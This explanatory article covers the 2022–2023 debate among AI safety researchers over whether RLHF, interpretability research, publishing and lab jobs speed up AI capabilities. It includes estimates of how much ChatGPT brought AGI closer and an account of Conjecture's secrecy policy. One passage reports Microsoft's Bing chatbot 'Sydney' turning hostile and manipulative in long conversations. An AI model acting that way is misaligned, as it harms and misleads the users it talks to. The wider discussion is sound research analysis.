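# Does AI safety work speed up AI capabilities? The debate of 2022 and 2023

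## What was the dispute, and how could safety work speed up AI?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. In 2022 and 2023, many people in the field argued over whether their own work was bringing dangerous AI closer. The debate took place mostly on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It covered much of the field's work: training chatbots on human ratings, studying the insides of neural networks, publishing results, taking jobs at AI companies and telling the public how soon powerful AI might arrive.

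An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, whether or not it does what people want. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and "timelines" are estimates of how long it will take to arrive. Shortening timelines means bringing AGI closer.

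In an August 2022 essay, also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explained why many people in AI safety wanted to delay superintelligent AI. They believed that unaligned AI could end the world and that nobody yet knew how to align it, so the best hope was a delay until somebody did. Alexander therefore found it odd that two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which he called the two biggest capabilities companies, and he compared the situation to Greenpeace and Exxon going to the same parties.

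People could want to delay AI and still want it built eventually. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, favored a pause on capabilities work. In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, his colleague Rob Bensinger (2022) reported that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would lose nearly all of the future's value.

Katja Grace (2022) observed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was already a popular norm among people with these worries. The dispute was mostly about which work broke the norm, and how badly. A model that interprets its instructions more accurately is less likely to do damage by getting them wrong, but it is also more capable. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) called a gain in capabilities from safety work a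 capabilities externality.

### Four routes to faster AI

The most discussed way safety work could speed up AI was by improving products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers worked on RLHF to get models to do what people want. But people will also pay for a chatbot that does what they want, and OpenAI used the method on ChatGPT. One commenter on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which defends his work on the method, called ChatGPT "by far the most successful AI product to date".

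Safety research can also reveal ways to make training more efficient. Suppose a safety researcher studying how a network learns notices that much of the training does nothing useful, and works out how to skip it. Any lab that hears of the trick can then train its next model faster. In its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), the alignment company Conjecture tried to stop such tricks from spreading.

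Safety work could also speed up AI through the people who do it. An engineer who joins a frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the best current level) to work on safety may end up fixing the code that trains the lab's other models. Her presence may also help the lab recruit people who would otherwise have stayed away. If she instead helps found a new, more careful lab, the existing labs have another competitor and more reason to hurry. Soares, in Bensinger's paraphrase, thought that doing better than rivals on one or two safety measures didn't come close to outweighing the harm of "adding another capabilities org to the world".

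The last route is publicity. If a researcher warns on television that AI may soon do most office work, an investor who is watching may see a business opportunity. Even careful measurement could have this effect. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*, wanted to fund better tests of language models but conceded that such tests might show off commercial uses and draw in investment.

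### What a verdict needs

Whether a piece of safety work that sped up AI did more harm than good depends on how large the speed-up was, how much of it would have happened anyway, how much the lost time mattered, and how much the work improved safety.

The "anyway" part is the counterfactual effect, meaning the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it, including others doing the same work later. Christiano relied on it in defending RLHF. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) was partly a reply to him, and warned researchers not to assume that an idea obvious to them is obvious to everyone. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. By Conjecture's account, the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game.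 A guess that someone else would soon have done the same work can be off by a decade. Fleming noticed what mold did to bacteria in 1928, and Grace points out that nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

Conjecture also argued that a slight gain now could bring catastrophe significantly earlier, because progress is roughly exponential in its early stages. This argument is weaker than it looks. If an early gain shifts an exponential curve forward by two months, every later level of capability arrives just two months sooner, even though the gap in capabilities keeps widening. The lost time grows only if the early gain also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting investors who would otherwise have kept their money elsewhere. That could well happen, but it needs separate evidence.

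Conjecture's point about how individual decisions add up is harder to rebut. If ten safety researchers would each have published the same idea, each can truthfully say that it would have come out anyway, but it might not have if all ten had kept quiet.

People also disagreed about whether extra time was worth much. Grace listed reasons she had heard for doubting it. Safety work might be most effective just before dangerous AI exists, in which case earlier years are worth little. Fast progress now might make later progress smoother. Advanced AI might also reduce other risks to human survival by more than the risk it adds.

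Here is how the pieces fit together, with every number invented. A safety team finds a new training technique, and AGI arrives six months sooner than it would in a world where nobody ever found it. Another lab would have found it eventually, so the team's own contribution is only two months. Each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Against that, the technique lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.9 points compared with a world without it, but the other lab's version would have supplied two thirds of that benefit. The team gets credit for 0.3 points:

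0.3 − (2 × 0.1) = 0.1 points safer

If a lost month does 0.2 points of harm instead of 0.1, the sum becomes 0.3 − 0.4, and the same technique leaves the world 0.1 points worse off. Anyone who discounts the harm because others would have done the work must discount the benefit for the same reason. Counting the full 0.9 points of benefit would make the technique look very good in either case.

### Serial and parallel research

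This kind of bookkeeping draws on an older idea, differential technological development, which means slowing the technologies that increase risk and speeding up the ones that reduce it. On this view, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, discusses the idea for biotechnology as well as AI.

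Some AI researchers took this to mean that their work was good on net, because it advanced alignment more than it advanced capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022) rejected that argument by distinguishing parallel research from serial research. Parallel research, such as observing how existing AI systems behave, goes faster when more people work on it. In serial research, nobody can start the next step until someone has understood the last. He counted theoretical work on minds as serial, along with the search for the right concepts to think about them. In the worst case, he thought, a field has to raise a new generation of researchers on half-baked ideas before anyone can see past them.

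He illustrated the point with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that can run in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and the work in each chain must be done in sequence, so adding people doesn't speed it up. If AGI is 26 years away, the chains can be finished with one year to spare. Capabilities work that brings AGI two years closer would then leave too little time to finish them, even if it delivered all 900 person-years of parallel research.

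The arithmetic is right, but Soares put the deadline where losing two years would do the most harm. The loss makes no difference if AGI is 40 years off, because the chains finish anyway, or if it is 15 years off, because they fail anyway. In his model, losing two years is fatal only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Suppose, as another invented assumption, that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point from 10 to 50 years from now. Then a two-year loss has a 5% chance of being fatal, and a two-month loss has a chance of about 0.4%, which is the point at which the technique in the worked example above does more harm than good.

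One commenter under Soares's note asked him for numbers and offered a guess. They thought the period that mattered was between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and that each doubling of it might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the future. If that period would last four years, shortening it by two months means losing about 0.03 to 0.06% of the future, roughly a tenth of the figure from Soares's model. If the loss is that small, the technique is easily worth having. Neither estimate deserves much trust, but they differ enough that whether the technique is worth having depends on which one is closer to the truth.

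Other commenters questioned the distinction itself. One asked whether building AGI also has serial steps. If it does, a safety researcher who contributes only to the parallel part of capabilities work isn't bringing AGI much closer. The same commenter suspected that Soares thought few serial steps to AGI remained. Another noted that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up enormously in wartime. The reply was that alignment was still very far from being a well-specified engineering problem.

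Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, puts a lot of hope in AIs doing alignment research themselves, and quickly, but adds that they will need time too. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, argues that adding researchers, human or artificial, only helps as far as someone can divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. That limit applies to capabilities research as much as to safety research, so it could lengthen AI timelines as well as slow safety work.

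### A rule for safety researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika instead tried to avoid the trade altogether. They suggested that safety research should aim not to raise general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a related series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote, says that safety research should "avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety".

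In practice, researchers test whether their method improves a safety goal and whether it also improves a measure of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. At a minimum, safety should improve relative to capabilities. More cautious researchers should look for methods that leave capabilities about the same. Soares's objection applies to the minimum standard, which still allows two steps of alignment for one of capabilities, but mostly not to the more cautious one.

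Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, where a model flags inputs unlike its training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so a researcher could report "safety progress" just by building a better classifier. They plotted accuracy against anomaly detection performance and showed that detection can improve without much gain in accuracy.

Other safety goals are harder to separate from capabilities. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (having the right level of confidence) and honesty. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised safety researchers to work on the last two, because improving accuracy also improves capabilities. They were wary of training on human preferences over general tasks, since "users prefer smarter models". Some researchers objected that certain safety problems can't be studied without more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika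 answered that plenty of neglected problems can be studied without them. They also turned the "others will do it anyway" argument into a reason to hold back, saying that safety researchers could leave the rest of the field to build the systems and study them afterwards.

The rule is useful because anyone can check it, but it only covers what a benchmark can measure. A chatbot that stops insulting customers may sell far better without scoring higher on any reasoning test. The two measurements also don't capture an engineer joining a lab or an investor hearing a warning, and they can't show what would have happened without the work.

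### Dates

- 29 July 2022: Conjecture publishes its internal policy on secrecy.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 December 2022: Grace publishes her essay on slowing down AI.
- 25 January 2023: Christiano publishes his defense of RLHF research.
- 15 February 2023: Conjecture publishes its reply.
- March 2023: the AI company Anthropic publishes *Core Views on AI Safety*, and OpenAI releases GPT-4.
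- 10 November 2023: Cotra publishes her survey on the risks of measuring what language models can do.

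## How much did research on human feedback speed up AI?

RLHF is the best test case for these arguments. Safety researchers at OpenAI adapted it to language models, the company used it to build ChatGPT, and ChatGPT set off an investment boom. Some of the people involved then tried to estimate how many weeks closer this had brought AGI.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to continue text rather than answer questions, a basic problem that RLHF helped with. According to Fortune (2022), if a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

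### How RLHF works

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made the chatbot. One of them, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and nontoxic, and wanted the model to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear.

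Next, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The gap between two scores should predict which answer people would choose:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is 73%, and if A is two points ahead, it is 88%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to rate these new answers, so developers can use a limited amount of human judgment to train the model on many more answers than people rated. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model's behavior differs too much from what it was before this step, because otherwise the model may learn to give strange answers that the reward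 model overrates.

Supervised fine-tuning only shows the model good answers. RLHF also makes the model less likely to repeat its own bad ones, which matters a lot to a company that doesn't want its chatbot to insult people.

### From the 2017 paper to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. By his account, most machine learning researchers he talked to before then thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He considered starting with artificial feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him to go straight to human feedback. The resulting 2017 paper used people's comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing agents.

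Work on language models took longer. An early prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano had hoped to finish such a project in the first half of 2018. He took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to put it into products, which resulted in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

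### Christiano's defense

Christiano defended this work in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT was released. He argued that researchers have to implement basic fixes before they can make much progress on harder problems. It's difficult to interest people in the ways RLHF might eventually fail if nobody has built it and seen it fail. He also thought the safety community was putting too much trust in weak arguments about what would go wrong, when it could build the systems and see what happened.

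More ambitious methods, such as debate and recursive reward modeling, reuse parts of RLHF because they also require a model to learn from scarce human judgments. In debate, two AI systems argue while a person judges them. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people evaluate work that they couldn't judge alone.

As for the downside, he argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more commercially over time, but by then, he thought, other people would certainly have built it.

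His last defense was that delay creates overhang, a buildup of unused potential for progress. If developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be more abrupt once they realized what it could do. Investment would also start from a lower base, leaving more room for a sudden jump. He thought it would be significantly better if the first transformative AI systems cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen late, on systems close to being dangerous, so he didn't put much value on early delay.

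The overhang argument has some force, but it depends on how much of a delay companies can later make up. Chips would have kept improving without ChatGPT, and a company that started late could have bought the better ones. But data centers and experienced staff don't accumulate unless someone is paying for them. Christiano claimed only that these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slower. The argument also conflicts with his point about revenue, because if RLHF hardly affected the business, avoiding it would have created hardly any overhang. He can still use either defense if the other fails, but he can't count both in full.

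One commenter told Christiano that if others would have built RLHF anyway, as he claimed, the safety researchers' work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. That's a fair answer, but it applies to the work's harms as well as its benefits.

### The $10 billion estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by the claim about revenue. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He had spent two years arguing with people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and many of them had defended the research by denying this. His best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed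 at least half of that effect to RLHF.

Habryka's $10 billion was an estimate of the effect on the whole industry, and he expected most of the money to be spent inside Google and at other AI companies. It is separate from the $10 billion in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which was in the headlines that month. *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* (Kahn, 2023) covered that deal the day after the companies formally announced it.

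Habryka also argued that RLHF wasn't inevitable, because 1.5 years had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and no other lab had built its own version except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. The gap was about 2.5 years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which slightly strengthens his argument because rivals had longer to copy the method. But OpenAI also improved the underlying model in that time, so RLHF can't have been the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

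Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He listed other things that had affected AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models). He said that if each got as much credit as Habryka was giving ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation there was to explain.

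He later conceded that this was partly a mistake, because variances add up rather than effect sizes. If AI investment typically swings by $100 billion (its standard deviation), its variance is 100², or 10,000 in billions of dollars squared. An independent factor that moves investment up or down by $10 billion contributes 10², or 100, so it would take a hundred such factors to account for all the variance. Their effects would sum to $1 trillion if they all moved investment in the same direction, but they mostly cancel out.

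Habryka and Christiano were also using different definitions. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting what large companies spent internally. He guessed that successful products could explain $50–125 billion of the variation from year to year, so $10 billion from ChatGPT would be only 8–20% of that. Another commenter thought the total was inflated, because $50 billion per company would pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment at each of four tech giants, whose entire workforces were around 100,000 to 200,000. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger share, so this objection doesn't obviously help Christiano's case.

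On Habryka's definition, $10 billion is 2–5% of the total, which Christiano was happy to accept. He guessed that a rise of this size would bring AGI 1–2 weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. That is about right, because if progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more in one year would add 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress, and diminishing returns would reduce that. His overall estimate for the ChatGPT release was 1–4 weeks.

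Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the new money would be aimed much more directly at AGI than most AI investment, so each dollar would speed things up 3–5 times as much. (The multiplier would be 5 if a dollar of AGI research sped things up ten times as much as a dollar of other AI work, and all of the new money but only a ninth of the old went to AGI research.) Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks, so the rest of Habryka's estimate has to come from his other reasons, especially a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He was at least as worried about the race itself as about the speedup, because he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI labs and thought their rivalry would make regulation harder.

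Long after the original post, Christiano added a footnote "wildly" guessing that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These two guesses are consistent, since 0.2–0.5% of four years is 3–7 days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. If each of those 100 people had contributed at least 0.3%, together they would account for at least 30% of all progress, which isn't absurd.

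People can easily mix up these estimates, because they measure different things:

| Who | What the estimate covers | How much closer AGI came |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano, in the later footnote | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

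None of these estimates is for RLHF alone. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's range becomes 4–8 weeks and Christiano's becomes half a week to two weeks, though Christiano would credit RLHF with less than half.

GPT-4's release date provides a rough check on the higher figures. Christiano thought the public would have discovered how good language models were by the time GPT-4 was released at the latest. OpenAI released it about 15 weeks after ChatGPT but had finished training it in August 2022, so its existence didn't depend on ChatGPT's success. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT made the boom start about 15 weeks earlier. For AGI to arrive 8–16 weeks sooner as a result, at least half of that head start would have to last until AGI arrived. That seems like a lot, given that chip design and much of the research were going ahead anyway. But OpenAI might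 have released GPT-4 without a popular chatbot, in which case the boom could have come later.

### Was it RLHF that made ChatGPT a hit?

The cleanest comparison available in early 2023 was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the older one by supervised fine-tuning on model outputs that people had rated highly, and the newer one by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences.

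This is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. Both models relied on human ratings, so the comparison tests only the reinforcement learning step and leaves out much of what research on human feedback had contributed. Models that differ little on ordinary tasks could still differ a lot when thousands of people are trying to make a chatbot say something horrible, and that difference could decide whether a big company has a product at all.

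Christiano put more weight on ChatGPT's chat format and ease of use. The people who built it mostly agreed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capabilities between ChatGPT and earlier models. Leike said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, but he also said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "more aligned with what humans want", which is what RLHF is for. He admitted that the team didn't know why it had gone viral.

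OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT, so the newer training wasn't available without the chat format for long enough to show whether it would have caught on by itself. The effects of the training and the format are also hard to separate in principle. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that the chat format had improved the training itself. He said raters had struggled to judge what counted as completing a text helpfully, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave.

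Schulman also gave the best available answer to whether OpenAI could have built something like ChatGPT without RLHF. He told Patel that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" using supervised fine-tuning, but probably not with a single round of training on human-written answers. They would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own outputs, which he described as a bit more like reinforcement learning. That supports both Christiano's view that a substitute existed and Habryka's view that it would have been much more trouble than plain imitation.

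Habryka thought he had found better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became hostile and manipulative in long conversations. The blogger Gwern guessed that Microsoft had rushed out an early GPT-4 trained with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Habryka argued that, if Gwern was right, Sydney showed what companies would have had without RLHF. He called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

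Microsoft later confirmed that the model was an early GPT-4, but Gwern's account of its training was still a guess. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. A New Yorker article, however, described Microsoft using RLHF on GPT-4, but didn't make clear whether this happened before the launch. By 1 March a Microsoft executive was referring to "RLHFed models" in Bing, which fits Habryka's prediction but doesn't establish what Sydney's training had lacked.

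Even if Gwern was right, Sydney was a rushed example of supervised fine-tuning, so it's poor evidence about what careful developers could have done without RLHF. Christiano pointed out that it kept repeating itself, a fault he didn't see in text-davinci-002 or in Google's LaMDA chatbot, neither of which used RLHF. Sydney was also reading live search results, including articles about its own bad behavior.

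The evidence suggests the effect was closer to Christiano's estimates than to Habryka's, mostly because workable substitutes existed. But Christiano was too dismissive of the research's commercial value. A method that makes a chatbot pleasant to use and hard to provoke is worth a lot to the company selling it, even if it barely raises benchmark scores.

Christiano made two concessions that matter more than the dispute over weeks. He had wanted RLHF early so that researchers could move on to methods such as debate, but most of that follow-up work didn't do well even on GPT-3. He had also expected interesting results from models about 100 times smaller than the work turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else until others built RLHF. This weakens the case that building it early was beneficial, regardless of how much harm it did.

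He also thought the strongest criticism of people like him was that they had helped to train language models at all, and that RLHF was a smaller matter. His footnote covers both kinds of work, so even the "few days" figure isn't for RLHF alone.

### Reinforcement learning since then

Reinforcement learning now contributes far more to capabilities than it did in 2022, but most of the new evidence is about a method other than learning from human feedback, so it doesn't show that Habryka was right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as math and code. The model's score on a hard high school math competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The reward came from automatic checks on the answers, with no human ratings and no model of human preferences.

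There is some dispute about how much new ability this kind of training creates. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that the original models could solve at least as many problems as the trained ones if they got enough attempts at each. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. That is still very useful in practice, and it resembles what RLHF did for GPT-3.

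The closest evidence on human feedback itself is from 2024, when Patel noted that the latest version of GPT-4 was about 100 points above the original on the Elo scale used in chess. That means people would prefer the newer version's answers to the original's about 64% of the time. Schulman said most of the gain came from post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, but he also credited better data and repeated rounds of deployment.

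Safety researchers may have contributed indirectly to the newer methods by showing that reinforcement learning on language models was practical and by building tools for it. It is unclear how much this helped. OpenAI had plenty of expertise in reinforcement learning from other sources. Schulman, for example, had worked on reinforcement learning algorithms since graduate school, and he turned to language models because of GPT-3.

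## Should alignment findings that might help AI developers be kept private?

People worried about RLHF because it was already in a product. Worries about interpretability, research into what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output, were mostly about results that nobody had found yet.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) wrote that he still supported interpretability research. He guessed that the field wasn't close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought it needed to grow, which secrecy would make harder. But he expected that if researchers ever understood neural networks well enough to matter for safety, they would stumble on serious capability improvements first. By then they would need to be working in private. He preferred a network of people at different organizations who shared findings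 freely with each other and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He was more bothered by openly published capabilities research, and thought anyone campaigning for secrecy should start there.

### How understanding a network could help someone improve it

Developers often improve models by trial and error. If a model keeps getting long sums wrong, a developer might try more data, then a bigger network, then a different training schedule, paying for a training run each time. A tool that showed where the network fails to carry a digit could let her skip most of those runs. It might also help her find which part of a network does something valuable, and then design a replacement that does the same job but uses less compute.

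Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, were most worried about AI systems using interpretability tools on themselves. People had already used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2, and a model that could explain its own neurons and write good code might be able to improve itself quickly. Their example of a past gain from interpretability is weaker. They cited Chinchilla, DeepMind's discovery that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of training data, but DeepMind found this by training many models of different sizes and comparing their results, which doesn't require looking inside them.

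### The two exceptions: H3 and Hyena

One commenter on Soares's post had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to advances in language models, both from the same lab within a few months. The commenter didn't name them, but they are almost certainly H3 and Hyena, which both involved Christopher Ré's group at Stanford.

Both papers tried to replace attention, the part of a transformer that compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with the others. Attention works very well, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had published a study of "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway, an induction head helps the model write "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs".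 The researchers argued that this kind of copying explains most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues turned this into a test. A small model reads a string of 30 symbols and has to recall which one came after a special marker. A model with attention scored 100%, while Gated State Spaces, an existing design that needs less computation, scored about 7%, barely better than guessing. A related test required models to remember several pairs of symbols. The team concluded from these failures that the more efficient designs were bad at remembering particular tokens and comparing tokens with each other. They built a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100% on the first test and 99.8% on the second.

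H3 also did better than Gated State Spaces on real text. It scored 21.0 on perplexity, the usual measure, where lower is better. Gated State Spaces scored 24.0 and a transformer of similar size scored 20.6. A hybrid of H3 and two ordinary attention layers scored 19.6, beating the transformer. This is only weak evidence that interpretability helped, because Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, just 0.2 points worse than the H3 hybrid.

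In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues made the tests harder and used them to work out which properties of attention a replacement needed. Their design matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. The savings grow with text length, because going from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens multiplies the computation needed for attention by about 1,000 and for Hyena's equivalent by less than 50. But the model in the perplexity comparison had 335 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-3 had about 500 times as many.

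Both teams took mainly a set of tests from interpretability. They still had to invent the layers, and much of H3's speed came from a separate algorithm for using the chips efficiently. The test with pairs of symbols was also older than Anthropic's study, so the teams might have reached the same results without that study.

### The case for publishing anyway

Several people told Soares, and others who shared his worry, that interpretability had hardly any record of improving AI. One commenter thought this might change, because testing new designs gets more expensive as models grow, which gives developers more reason to look for ideas elsewhere.

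The commenter 1a3orn, replying to Soares, argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. If progress depends on building good software tools, those tools need thousands of users who complain, fix bugs and add features, as happened with the programming libraries that AI developers use now. 1a3orn accepted that sharing the tools would probably speed up capabilities, but thought that a world where capabilities were six months further along after five years and everyone could look inside their models fairly easily would still be better than one without the tools.

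The debate over serial research produced rough estimates of the harm from losing those six months. In Soares's toy model, with AGI equally likely at any point from 10 to 50 years from now, losing six months has about a 1.25% chance of being fatal. By a commenter's guess, the loss is about 0.1 to 0.2% of the future. To make up for this, the tools would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point at most. That is a modest reduction for tools that every developer uses, provided that they can find the problems that matter.

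Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) discussed the question most fully, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the actual steps a network carries out. They thought publication was good by default because it lets more people build on a result, helps newcomers get noticed, attracts academics and makes researchers check their work more carefully. They knew of no case where an attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. However, they had confirmed with the researchers behind two capabilities papers that the induction-head study was a core motivation for that work.

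They didn't find it very reassuring that there were few examples of interpretability helping capabilities. It may have helped so little only because it isn't good enough yet, in which case it hasn't done much for safety either. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

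"Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?" (2023) recommended deciding case by case how widely to share a finding. A researcher can show it to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put it on a preprint server or submit it to a conference, and each step reaches more people who might use it to build stronger AI. The post argued that basic insights into how networks work were the riskiest, because they could change how developers design or train models. Methods for detecting something inside a model seemed safer, and further examples of a known phenomenon seemed safer still.

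This is sensible advice, but it requires researchers to predict how others will use their work. One commenter doubted that anyone could. They compared the science of neural networks to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into a part for reactors and a part for bombs, and thought it would often take years after an insight was published to learn whether it had helped safety or capabilities.

Another commenter thought the worry was overblown because so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that a published result would help interpretability far more in relative terms. If, to use invented numbers, open publication sped up interpretability by 5% and capabilities by 0.05%, then over ten years interpretability would gain six months and AGI would come about two days sooner. James Payor drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. He admired Anthropic's work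 on transformers but thought publishing it had probably been harmful, because many more people were ready to use it for capabilities, and improving a network is easier than understanding it. Whether publishing does harm depends on how useful a typical finding is to someone building models, which the ratio of researchers doesn't show. H3 and Hyena suggest that a typical finding was slightly useful.

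Two people in the thread nearly bet on whether any interpretability piece by Chris Olah, a leading researcher at Anthropic, would make a top ten of what good machine learning engineers recommend reading. One was willing to bet against it at even odds, while the other would only bet on Olah at 2:1. The first put the chance at around 20% and the second apparently above 33%, so they were closer than their argument had suggested.

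Some researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought publication was the wrong focus. Stephen Casper said that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, mostly agreed, and called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He also told newcomers to stop worrying, since someone's first project without a mentor is very unlikely to accidentally advance capabilities. But Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that the more useful interpretability is for safety, the more it will also help capabilities. If so, researchers who avoid risky projects will also miss some of the most valuable ones.

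### Conjecture's secrecy policy

Conjecture had already tried to turn this kind of caution into rules. Its July 2022 policy concerned "infohazards", a word it admitted people used both for information that hurts whoever hears it and for information that makes a collective disaster more likely if it spreads. Conjecture meant the second, specifically anything that would speed up AGI. Some writers prefer "exfohazard" for this, because the information harms people other than the person who knows it.

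Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels: secret, private and public. Staff could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with members of named groups, such as another alignment organization. They could discuss public projects with anyone. Every secret or private project had an access document recording who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, acted as coordinator and knew every secret. New work that might conceivably improve capabilities was supposed to start out secret.

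The policy listed five things that staff should presume to be dangerous:

- leaking code that trains networks faster
- leaking a new technique for doing so
- leaking a new theory that leads to such a technique
- revealing that Conjecture has used a technique of this kind that someone else has already published
- revealing that Conjecture is interested in using one

The last two may look odd, since the technique is already public. Conjecture considered these disclosures dangerous because they draw more attention to it.

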